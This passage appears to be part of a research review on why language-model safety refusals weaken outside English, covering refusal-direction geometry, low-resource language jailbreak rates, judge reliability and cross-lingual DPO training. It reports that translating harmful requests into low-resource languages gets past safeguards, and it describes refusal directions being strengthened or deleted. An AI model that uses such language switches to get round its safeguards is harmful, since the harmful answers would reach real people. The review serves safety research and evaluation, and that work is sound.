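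### The refusal direction

Take a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the model's hidden state h just before it starts to answer each one. The *refusal direction* is the difference between the two averages:

r = average h(harmful) − average h(harmless)

Every layer has its own r. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed r at many layers and kept the one that most affected whether the model refused. They did this in 14 languages, using requests in English and Google Translate's translations of them into the other 13.

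The refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages, which is the coordinate alignment that premise 2 requires. They also affected the models' behavior. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B's hidden states stopped the model from complying with harmful requests in most of the languages, but in Yoruba, compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

A shared direction is of little use if harmful and harmless requests lie close together along it. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how well the two groups separate. For each request, let a be its average distance to requests of its own kind and b its average distance to requests of the other kind. The separation score (statisticians call it the silhouette score) is the average of

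(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is near 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama 3.1, it was 0.50 for English, 0.24 for Thai, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.22 for German.

Wang and colleagues conclude that weak separation is a key reason why models refuse less reliably outside English, but their results only partly support this. Yoruba had a separation score of 0.32 in the same model, well above German, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The researchers explain that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group is close to the harmless requests.

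### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three more and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
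| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Here separation and refusal do fall together. Belarusian, a close relative of Russian, had a refusal direction nearly parallel to the English one, while the directions for the other three languages differed substantially from it. Ivanova measured these directions at layer 30, where the cosine between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01.

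Strengthening the English refusal direction cut compliance to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. So the later layers can turn the English signal into a refusal of a Tajik request, though not reliably. The researcher added that signal, so the result doesn't show that Tajik requests produce it on their own.

The Bashkir direction might also exist at other layers. Ivanova found that it was most similar to the English direction at layers 35 to 40, and that the Tajik direction was most similar to it at layers 20 to 25. A comparison at layer 30 alone would miss both peaks. The directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect on refusal in any language, including their own. This may be weak evidence about the languages, because Wang's procedure discards harmful requests that the model shows no tendency to refuse, which leaves few to average if the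 model complies with nine out of ten.

Tajik and Persian speakers can largely understand each other, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet. In a separate study described below, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B refused 67% of harmful requests in Persian. The two studies used different models and judges, but the large gap between the Tajik and Persian results suggests that the problem lies partly in how the model processes written Tajik, rather than in what Tajik speakers mean.

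### Four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then wrote a second version of each that was closer to how people in their community would ask it. The table shows the cosine between each language's direction and the English one at layer 16, using the literal translations.

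| | Mistral | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Hausa | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Amharic | 0.07 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Swahili | −0.15 | 0.46 | −0.02 |

Apart from Swahili in Llama, the similarity is close to zero. The researchers also calculated how much of the English direction each language retains:

retained share = (r(English) · r(language)) / (r(English) · r(English))

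This measure takes account of length as well as angle. It was 27% for Swahili in Llama and below 10% everywhere else. Cultural adaptation changed the cosines by only about 0.1 at most, but some of the adaptations were slight. In one Swahili question about a fake bank account, the only change was from one word for "fake" to another.

Oppong and colleagues take these results as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm in the languages they studied. But their harmless requests came from a different collection for almost every language. The Twi requests, for example, came from a set of English–Twi translations, and the English requests came from a set of safety prompts. Each direction therefore combines the difference between harmful and harmless requests with any other differences between the two collections, such as length, subject and style.

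Suppose that harm adds the same vector of length 1 in English and in Twi, and that the difference between collections adds a vector of length 3 in each language. Suppose also that these two longer vectors are at right angles to the harm vector and to each other. The English and Twi directions then have a dot product of 1 and a length of √10 each, so their cosine is only 1/10 even though the model represents harm identically in both languages.

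The same problem affects the comparison within each language. The directions from literal and adapted questions had cosines of 0.95 to 0.996 with each other, but both come from subtracting the same harmless average. In the example above, that shared average would produce a cosine of 0.9 even if the two harm vectors were at right angles.

### A signal too weak to trigger refusal

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) reached a different result in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 in 23 languages, using translations of the same harmful and harmless requests. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili and Amharic.

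The researchers computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored every request by its dot product with that direction. They then measured how often a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one in the same language. Guessing would give 0.5. Most languages were above 0.85, and even the weakest results for low-resource languages were far above chance.

However, harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. For example, a model might refuse any request that scores above 6, with harmful requests in English scoring around 10 and harmless ones around 2. If the Swahili scores are around 5 and 1, they still separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, but the model refuses none of them. This fits another of their findings, that low-resource languages needed a larger push along the direction before refusals peaked.

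Aziz and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues both tested Swahili and Amharic on versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but their results conflict. If the Amharic direction is at right angles to the English one, English-like scores should not separate harmful Amharic requests from harmless ones so well. The most likely explanation is the unmatched harmless requests, although the studies also used different layers, and Aziz and colleagues derived their direction from ten languages instead of one.

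Even so, high scores do not prove that a model recognises harm, because the direction may partly track subject matter. The harmful requests came from collections of dangerous or abusive instructions, and the harmless ones came from a general set of everyday tasks. If so, a request for an article about weapons would score higher than a request for a recipe, even if the article had a harmless purpose.

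*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) avoids much of this problem by using 100 matched pairs of malicious and benign requests. In a multilingual model, the directions for harm had a cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and Indian languages such as Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam, and 0.95 among the Indian languages. This is the clearest evidence here that languages can share a representation of harm.

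The same work separates two directions that are both called the "refusal direction". One, measured while the model reads the request, distinguishes malicious from benign requests. The other, measured where the answer begins, is associated with refusing. The two were almost at right angles in every language, with cosines between 0.04 and 0.15. So a model can represent harm the same way in English and Tamil without refusing equally often, because refusal also requires a link from the first direction to the second.

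In some cases that connection seems to be the weak point. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier that read the hidden states and strengthened the direction whenever it classified a request as harmful. With Amharic requests in Qwen2.5, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful ones, but the model still answered more than half of all harmful requests. For Gemma-2, nearly all the remaining failures were requests the classifier had missed.

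### Shared safety pathways

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of a model that are shared across languages and through which safety training might act. They studied English and nine other languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Nepali. They first identified the neurons (individual units of the network) that contributed strongly to refusals of harmful requests but not to ordinary answers. They then linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if both tended to be active on the same harmful requests, or if changing the first noticeably changed the second. They call these links safety pathways.

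Only a small part of each language's pathways also appeared in English, but languages that shared more pathways with English gave fewer harmful responses. Intervening on the shared pathways in Llama 3.1 changed the harmful response rate on one test by 21 percentage points, while intervening on an equal number of random pathways changed it by 0.2 points. In Gemma-2, training the shared pathways on other languages also reduced harmful responses in languages left out of the training.

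This supports premise 3 for how models produce a refusal. It is weaker evidence about what triggers one, because Miao and colleagues found the pathways using harmful requests already paired with a refusal. A Swahili refusal could use the same neurons as an English one, but a new Swahili request might still fail to activate them. Shared pathways and safety could also be linked only because both probably increase with the amount of training text in a language.

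### Did the model understand the request?

A model might comply with a harmful request because it only partly understands what is being asked. It might also fail to refuse but produce harmless nonsense. In Ivanova's study, anything other than a refusal counts as compliance. For Belarusian, the compliance rate was about 24%, but only 16% of the responses were harmful.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured understanding by asking models to summarize the harmful goal of a request in English. Four models with 3 to 14 billion weights identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. The other models tested identified 60.1% to 94.7% in those languages. The four smaller models gave harmful responses less often in the lower-resource languages than in English (52.7% compared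 with 64.3%). This was because their answers failed more often (22.0% of requests compared with 8.2%), and they did not refuse more often.

In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) strengthened the English refusal direction in several models and counted many more refusals in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. A single person checked 128 answers and found that in the models with 7 or 8 billion weights, most of these "refusals" were statements that the model didn't understand the language. In a model with 70 billion weights, 92% of the Yoruba refusals were genuine.

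Faruna also reports that the method failed for Arabic in every model and attributes this to a mismatch in geometry. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that Arabic shared the refusal direction. The two studies' results differ even for the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, which refused 11% of harmful Arabic requests in Faruna's test and about 84% in Wang's. Differences in the requests or in how the researchers counted refusals probably explain much of this gap, so the Arabic result provides little evidence about geometry.

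One way to rule out misunderstanding is to count only the requests that a model can restate correctly. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tried this with Google's Gemini, which recovered the full content of 70.4% of the translated prompts. In a pilot, the restriction roughly halved one of the estimated effects on unsafe answers. But it also changes the sample, because the prompts that remain may be simpler or more explicit.

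The absence of a shared direction is the least supported of the three explanations for a missing refusal. It may be true of Bashkir in one model, but the matched comparisons count against it for Swahili, Amharic, Hindi and Tamil. The other two explanations are hard to tell apart. A model that recognizes only a few words of an Amharic request may detect a dangerous subject without working out what the person wants. This would produce the pattern Aziz and colleagues found, in which scores are in the right order but too low. Because they did not test whether the models understood the requests, their title rules out failures of representation more firmly than their evidence does.

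Native speakers' judgments don't necessarily establish whether a model understood a request. Oppong and colleagues describe Mistral's Swahili answer to a request for help selling stolen goods as proof that the model understood and complied, but the note attached to the same example describes the model's understanding as limited.

### Translations and judges

Nearly all these studies used software to translate their requests from English. If the translation makes a request less clear, the hidden states will show a weaker signal of harm even in a model that reads the language perfectly. Researchers usually check for this by translating the requests back into English and scoring their similarity to the originals. Wang and colleagues obtained 91 out of 100 for Dutch and 72 for Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues reused the Yoruba translations and obtained 92 for the harmful requests with the same type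 of score, so the result evidently depends heavily on the software. The check also can't show whether a Yoruba speaker would find a sentence natural or as offensive as the original.

Human review of translations helps, but it has limits. No native speakers reviewed Ivanova's translations into Bashkir, a Turkic language; the review relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. In the study by Oppong and colleagues, a question about American Indians became a question about people from India who were born in America when it was adapted from English into Hausa.

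Unlike comparisons of hidden states, refusal rates depend on a judgement of the answers, usually made by another model. Wang and colleagues translated each answer into English and gave it to WildGuard, a program that classifies English text. Aziz and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge the answers. Both studies tested the same three models on the same collection of requests, so their refusal rates should be similar.

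| | English, WildGuard | English, GPT-4o-mini | Yoruba, WildGuard | Yoruba, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 98.1 | 92.7 | 17.1 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 26.0 | 43.5 |
| Gemma-2 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 43.4 | 66.6 |

The English figures differ by at most about 5 points, but the Yoruba figures for Gemma-2 differ by 23. GPT-4o-mini also classified 39.8% of Qwen2.5's responses to *harmless* Yoruba requests as refusals, which means many of Qwen2.5's apparent refusals had little to do with whether the request was harmful.

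Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 answers in the six low-resource languages. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5% of them. However, they decided that 32 of the 146 answers it classed as refusals were not refusals, and they found only 13 refusals it missed. The true refusal rates in these languages are therefore probably lower than the study reports, and the gap with English is probably wider.

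## Measuring safety outside English

Early tests found large differences between languages in how often a model gave harmful responses, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. If the first three premises held completely, the rate would be about the same in every language.

In 2023, harmful requests in low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 1% in English. A 2024 study found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

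Later tests found lower rates of unsafe answers to single requests. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 75 harmful requests. None of the English answers was unsafe, though with only 75 requests the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog each had between five and eight unsafe answers, or 9.3% across the five languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes a replication by Marx and Dunaiski in which single requests that had worked earlier mostly failed on newer models. Longer conversations in the same languages still led to harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time.

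The rate of harmful responses doesn't show why a model failed. The model may be unsafe in every language, the request may be unusually hard to handle, or the translation may be wrong.

### A statistical model of the causes

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated these causes with a method that examiners use to distinguish a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They used 315 harmful requests in ten languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They sent each request ten times in each language to each of 61 configurations of commercial models that they class as closed, and collected 1.9 million responses. A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how much chance affects its choice of words. The 61 configurations came from only 16 models, mostly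 the smaller and faster ones sold by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek.

For model j, request i and language L, the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ( α(i) · [ θ(j) + δ(j, L) − β(i) − γ(L) − τ(i, L) ] )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Four of the terms carry most of the explanation:

- θ is the model's overall robustness.
- β is the difficulty of the request, meaning how hard it is for models to answer it safely in English.
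- γ is the difficulty of the language, which is the same for every model and request.
- τ is the request's own language gap, the extra difficulty it has in one language after the other terms have been taken into account.

The term δ allows a particular model to be better or worse in a particular language, and α measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

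Suppose θ is 2, α is 1, and β and δ are 0. The model answers the English request safely with probability σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili has a γ of 0.5, the probability falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If this request also has a τ of 3 in Swahili, it falls to σ(−1.5), or 18%. A language can therefore have a small general gap but a very large gap on a single request.

The data can't fully separate γ, a language's general difficulty, from τ, the gap for an individual request. Adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from every Swahili τ leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 requests that behaved most similarly across languages and kept their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of τ were small. In simulations, the method worked well when some requests were harder in the other language and others were easier. When half the requests were harder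 and none were easier, 60% of the chosen requests were unsuitable, which is worse than choosing at random. The separate estimates of γ and τ are therefore less certain than their sum.

### Models that are less safe in English

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations gave harmful answers more often in English than in any other language, including low-resource languages. This group consisted of all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Most models appear in several configurations, so the 22 are not independent cases, but the proportion was similar (6 of 16) when Zhang and colleagues counted each model once.

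Grok gave harmful answers much more often in English (22.0%) than in Javanese (15.4%), Swahili (14.7%) or Bengali (12.3%). The researchers checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages. They found this in only 2.2% of the answers they examined, and leaving those out changed the rates by less than one percentage point. However, their check counted any refusal, and any answer that engaged with the content at all, as understanding, so a model that understood half of a Javanese request and gave a harmless answer would have passed.

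On a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, this time including eight GPT ones. People wrote both sets in English before translation, so the requests might work best in their original wording. Zhang and colleagues argue that this should affect all model families, but the reversal appeared only in some. They have no explanation for the reversal.

So low-resource languages are not always the least safe, and a model's developer can matter more than the language. Grok models that answer without reasoning first responded harmfully to 35.4% of the English requests. They had less safety to carry over to other languages, so these results don't mean that Grok's English safety training carried over especially well.

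Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their formula could predict the results for a language they had left out. They scored it by how often it gave a randomly chosen safe answer a higher probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The formula averaged 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Predictions based only on how often each model answered safely in the other languages scored 0.701. The formula did equally well without τ, which nobody can estimate for a language without data.

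Knowing the model and the request therefore helps a lot in predicting the risk of a harmful answer in a new language, which supports the idea that safety behaviour is partly shared across languages. But the score depends only on how the predictions are ranked within a language. If every answer in Swahili were more likely to be harmful than its English counterpart, the ranking, and therefore the score, could stay the same. A developer would still need to test the model in Swahili to find out how often it fails there.

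### Mistranslated requests

Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and another 66 to have noticeable problems. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ over the whole dataset, but it mattered more for the largest gaps. Six of these involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance.

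One Bengali translation turned a request about stealing a car into a question about warming one up. Fewer than half of the answers counted as safe, although a helpful answer to the translated question would be harmless. Translations of the same request account for seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study.

This also weakens Zhang and colleagues' finding that large gaps are concentrated in requests about physical harms, such as theft and weapons. Among the 100 largest gaps, the average τ was 4.02 for theft and 2.17 for discrimination. Without the seven cases of the car request, the theft average falls to about 2.1. The average for weapons, 2.70, doesn't depend on that request.

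Some of the English requests were also poor tests. GPT-5.2, which graded the answers, rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless. One was a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, and a model that refuses to answer such a question is scored as safe.

### When a failed answer looks safe

A model can also look safe because it writes a language badly. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, use the term "incidental non-assistance" for cases where a model fails to help with a harmful request only because its answer is garbled, incomplete or irrelevant.

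Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in a low-resource language. It understands all the English requests, refuses 90 and answers 10 harmfully. In the other language it understands only 60, of which it refuses 54 and answers 6 harmfully. It can't recognise the harm in the remaining 40. It gives garbled answers to 28 of them, and for the other 12 it picks up enough of the subject to include something harmful in its answer.

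| Measure | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 10% | 18% |
| Anything other than a refusal | 10% | 46% |
| Harmful answers to requests the model understood | 10% | 10% |

The gap is 8 points, 36 points or zero, depending on the measure. The 8-point gap matters most to people who could be hurt by harmful answers. The measure that gives zero comes closest to testing whether safety training carries over, because it leaves out failures of comprehension. We can't predict from any of these measures what will happen as the model improves. If the model learns to understand the 40 requests, it may refuse most of them, but if only its writing improves, some of the 28 garbled answers may become harmful.

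Azime and colleagues scored safety and language quality separately, each from 0 to 100. They wrote requests about situations in particular African countries, then compared answers in ten African languages with answers to the English versions.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
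| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Among these four models, the safety gap ranges from 2 to 44 points and is largest for the model whose African-language answers are worst written. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers, which may have favoured the top scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, because both models come from the same developer.

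Wang and colleagues counted 83% of Llama 3.1's answers to harmful Yoruba requests as compliance, while *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* found unsafe answers to at most 11% of the requests in any language. The model's low language score may help explain the difference, since many answers that were not refusals were probably too poor to be harmful. The studies also used different requests. The 11% figure may be too low, because it comes from a small version of Llama Guard, a program that labels text as safe or unsafe. Azime and colleagues found that Llama Guard programs tend to miss harmful requests in African languages.

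*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids garbled answers by giving the model ready-made answers and comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. This prevents poor writing from affecting the result, but the model may still misunderstand the request, and its preference between two given answers doesn't show what it would write by itself.

### How developers test other languages

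Developers publish some of their safety tests in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how the model responded to harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. All seven are widely spoken, and none is an African language such as Swahili or Amharic. The model's answers to harmful requests were harmless 94.67% of the time through its programming interface, with no added instructions. The figure was 99.53% on Anthropic's website, where the model receives additional safety instructions. The model refused none of the harmless requests through the interface and 0.34% of them on the website.

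These results combine all seven languages. If each language had the same number of requests, 94.67% could mean the same rate in every language, or about 63% in one and 100% in the other six. The website figure leaves much less room for a low rate in one language, since none could then be below about 96.7%.

Average scores across languages have hidden failures in individual languages. Yong and colleagues reanalysed published results for ten languages and found that Vicuna, an early open model, had an average harmlessness score of 69.3 but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. Models can also rank differently by their average than by their worst language. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 compared with 82.2) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 compared with 70.1).

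OpenAI's main tests instead group conversations by type of harm, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The conversations are representative of difficult cases from real use, and the tests cover a language only as well as these conversations do.

*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends reporting results separately by language and type of harm. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious cyberattacks, for which most tests are in English. Most multilingual safety tests, on any topic, cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The brief proposes full testing for a set of priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum standard of safety for low-resource languages. Tests of deliberate misuse should cover more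 languages than tests of ordinary use, because an attacker can choose a language where safeguards are weak.

The brief also advises developers to test the model and the finished product separately. A product may include programs that screen requests and answers, so a failure in Swahili could come from the model, the screening or both.

AI judges also need checking in each language. The Frontier Model Forum describes a joint exercise in which government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere translated more than 6,000 test requests into ten languages. AI judges disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has a lot of digital text, so AI judges can be unreliable even in well-resourced languages.

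### Safety data that begins in English

The data for these tests and for safety training still comes mostly from English. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that researchers had studied the safety of models in English almost ten times as often as in Chinese, the next most studied language. Half of the English-only safety papers didn't say which language they studied. Of 24 top-ranked models with published reports, 20 supported many languages, but only five reports mentioned multilingual safety training and testing.

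Nominal coverage has since grown. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that one screening program covers 17 languages and another covers 119, but that the multilingual training data for both relies substantially on machine translations of English safety data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) finds that open multilingual safety data is still scarce, and that requests adapted to local circumstances reveal failures that direct translations miss.

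Even data about local circumstances is often first written in English. For AfriGuard, an AI model wrote the situations, requests and answers in English, and Google's software translated them into the ten African languages. Native speakers then checked whether the situations were realistic and corrected the translations. These checks can remove mistakes and implausible details, but they don't add dangers that the model left out of the English text.

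## What English-only safety training achieves

The experiments on refusal and the tests of harmful responses mostly examined finished models, whose developers rarely say which languages they used for safety training. If such a model declines a harmful Swahili request, its English training may have carried over, or it may have learned from Swahili examples. To test premise 3 directly, researchers have to train the same model on examples in different languages and compare the results.

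Many of them use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a simple form of preference training. Let c be the chosen response to a request and r the rejected one. If P₀ is the probability of a response before training and P is its probability now, DPO adjusts the weights to minimize

−log σ( β · [ log( P(c) / P₀(c) ) − log( P(r) / P₀(r) ) ] )

where σ is again the function that turns any number into a probability, and the constant β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The expression shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. When both responses are in English, nothing in the formula refers to Swahili. The effect on Swahili answers depends on which weights the training changes.

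### Early successes

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to make models write less abusive text. They trained on about 25,000 English preference pairs, then gave the models text openings in 17 languages that tend to provoke toxic continuations. mGPT, a small multilingual model, wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 46.8% of the openings before training and 3.9% afterwards. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the figure fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The researchers think it fell proportionally less because they trained only a small set of added weights in the larger models.

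They also found why the training carried over to other languages. Using English text, they identified 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons that promoted toxic words. Turning these neurons down by hand lowered the average toxicity score across all 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO had also reduced the activity of the same neurons in every language. This is what premise 3 predicts. Toxicity fell most in languages where the hidden state of a sentence was closest to that of its English translation (correlation 0.73). Those languages also tend to be related to English and to have more training text, so the correlation doesn't prove that this similarity was the cause.

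Another early success concerned reward models, which score a model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) found that a reward model trained in one language could guide training in another, sometimes better than one trained in that second language. The paper tested summarization and conversation, but not refusal.

Earlier researchers found that English training to refuse malicious requests carried over only weakly to other languages. One possible reason is that a model can avoid toxic writing by suppressing certain concepts in its output, but it must recognise what the user wants before it can refuse.

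### Refusals in 12 European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested refusals with a dataset called RefusEU. It covers six high-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six with fewer resources (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). AI models wrote harmful requests in each language, and the response marked as preferred is always a refusal. The researchers started from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights whose refusal direction other developers had deleted, so the models answered most harmful requests. They trained each model with DPO on different mixtures of languages.

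| Training examples | Number | 8B, all languages | 8B, six lower-resource | 70B, all languages | 70B, six lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4 | 59.0 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| All twelve (balanced) | 34,668 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

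The figures are harmful response rates in percent.

Training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful responses in every language. But in the 70B model, an average of 9.1% of responses in the lower-resource languages were still harmful, compared with 0.05% in English, and the rate in Slovenian was 19.8%. Balanced training reduced the lower-resource average to 0.8%. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough to ensure safety in other languages.

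That conclusion fits the 70B model better than the 8B model. The paper describes balanced training as the best choice for both sizes, but in its results the 8B model has a lower average after English-only training (2.5%) than after balanced training (3.5%).

The balanced set also had twelve times as many examples as the English one, so the improvement in the 70B model could come from more data as well as more languages. However, the set with six high-resource languages had six times as many examples as the English set, and the rate in the lower-resource languages was still 5.2%. Examples in those languages therefore probably helped, although only a run with about 35,000 English examples could settle the question.

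The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with roughly equal amounts of data, and found that safety training carried over best from English. English examples protected Latvian better than Latvian examples did (6.2% harmful responses compared with 8.1%), and they also worked better than same-language examples for six of the ten other non-English languages. Transfer to English was much weaker. After training on Latvian alone, the model still gave harmful responses to 35% of the harmful English requests.

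English-only training may have worked partly by reviving Llama's earlier training, because deleting the refusal direction probably leaves much of what the model had learned about harmful requests. But revival can't fully explain the 8B model's result, because the original Llama, with its refusals intact, gave harmful responses to 18.5% of requests in lower-resource languages, compared with 3.3% after English-only training. The training and test requests came from the same procedure, which may have made the test easier. On two other tests, which measured toxic text, every training mixture lowered the rate from about 20% to below 5%, with little difference between mixtures.

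After English-only training, the 8B model also answered much less often in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The model's low rates don't reflect this problem, because an English refusal counts as safe even if the user can't read it. Scores on a general knowledge exam changed by less than one percentage point on average, but the exam doesn't test whether a model trained only on refusals now declines harmless requests too.

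### Weaker transfer

*AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) compared fine-tuning in English alone with fine-tuning in English and Italian, using small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. It used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate good answers without seeing rejected ones. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason, since Italian has plenty of text and is related to English. Training in both languages did not reliably fix this, and repeatedly did worse than other methods, such as adding safety instructions to the prompt. The fine-tuning itself therefore seems to be part of the problem. By contrast, RefusEU's DPO training cut harmful responses in Italian from 64.3% to 2.9% in the 8B model using only English examples.

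Transfer is weakest for languages far from English. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with English DPO and tested it in ten languages. The average share of safe answers rose from 59.6% to 66.4%. Bengali and Urdu each gained about 17 points, but Kurdish gained only 5, and Swahili went from 6.1% to 7.2%.

English training also carried over less in larger models. In Swahili it added 23 points for a model with 1.5 billion weights, 11 for one with 3 billion and 1 for one with 7 billion. Bu and colleagues suggest that smaller models depend more on a space shared by all their languages, while larger ones develop separate parts for each language. RefusEU also found that English-only training left more harmful responses in the 70B model than in the 8B one. Anthropic's comparison of two models, however, had suggested that the larger one shares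 more between languages. All these comparisons involve few models, and none of the controlled training runs used a model as large as today's leading commercial ones.

Mistaken refusals can also be specific to English. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about groups of people when they were written in English, but none of them when they were written in Swahili. Most of these prompts concerned race or ethnicity. We would expect this result if the model had learned part of its safety behavior from English wording instead of from a concept of harm shared across languages. But OpenAI's training data is not public, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the training language contributed.

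Training a model to forget has a similar problem. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) tested ways to remove facts about fictional authors from several models. Most methods failed to remove the facts in languages other than the one used for training. The best method located the part of the weights associated with the facts and removed it. Its effects carried over better from English to other languages than from other languages to English, and better still when the researchers trained on several languages at once. Whether a change carries over therefore depends on the training method as well as on the model's shared concepts.

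### Training for agreement between languages

If languages don't share enough of the path from a harmful request to a refusal, training can push them to share more. Bu and colleagues do this by adding a second goal to English DPO. They translate each training request into the other languages and take the hidden state at its last token in each one. A linear map, learned during the same training, converts these hidden states into new vectors, which they scale to length 1 and place side by side in a table. The table's singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … show how the vectors spread over different directions. If all the vectors lie along one line, only s₁ is above zero. The added goal is to minimize

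−log( e^(s₁/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T) + …) )

where T is a constant. With two languages whose vectors have a cosine of c ≥ 0, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). At right angles both are 1, and for identical vectors they are √2 and 0. Minimizing the expression therefore moves the two vectors towards the same line, which brings the model closer to premise 2 by design.

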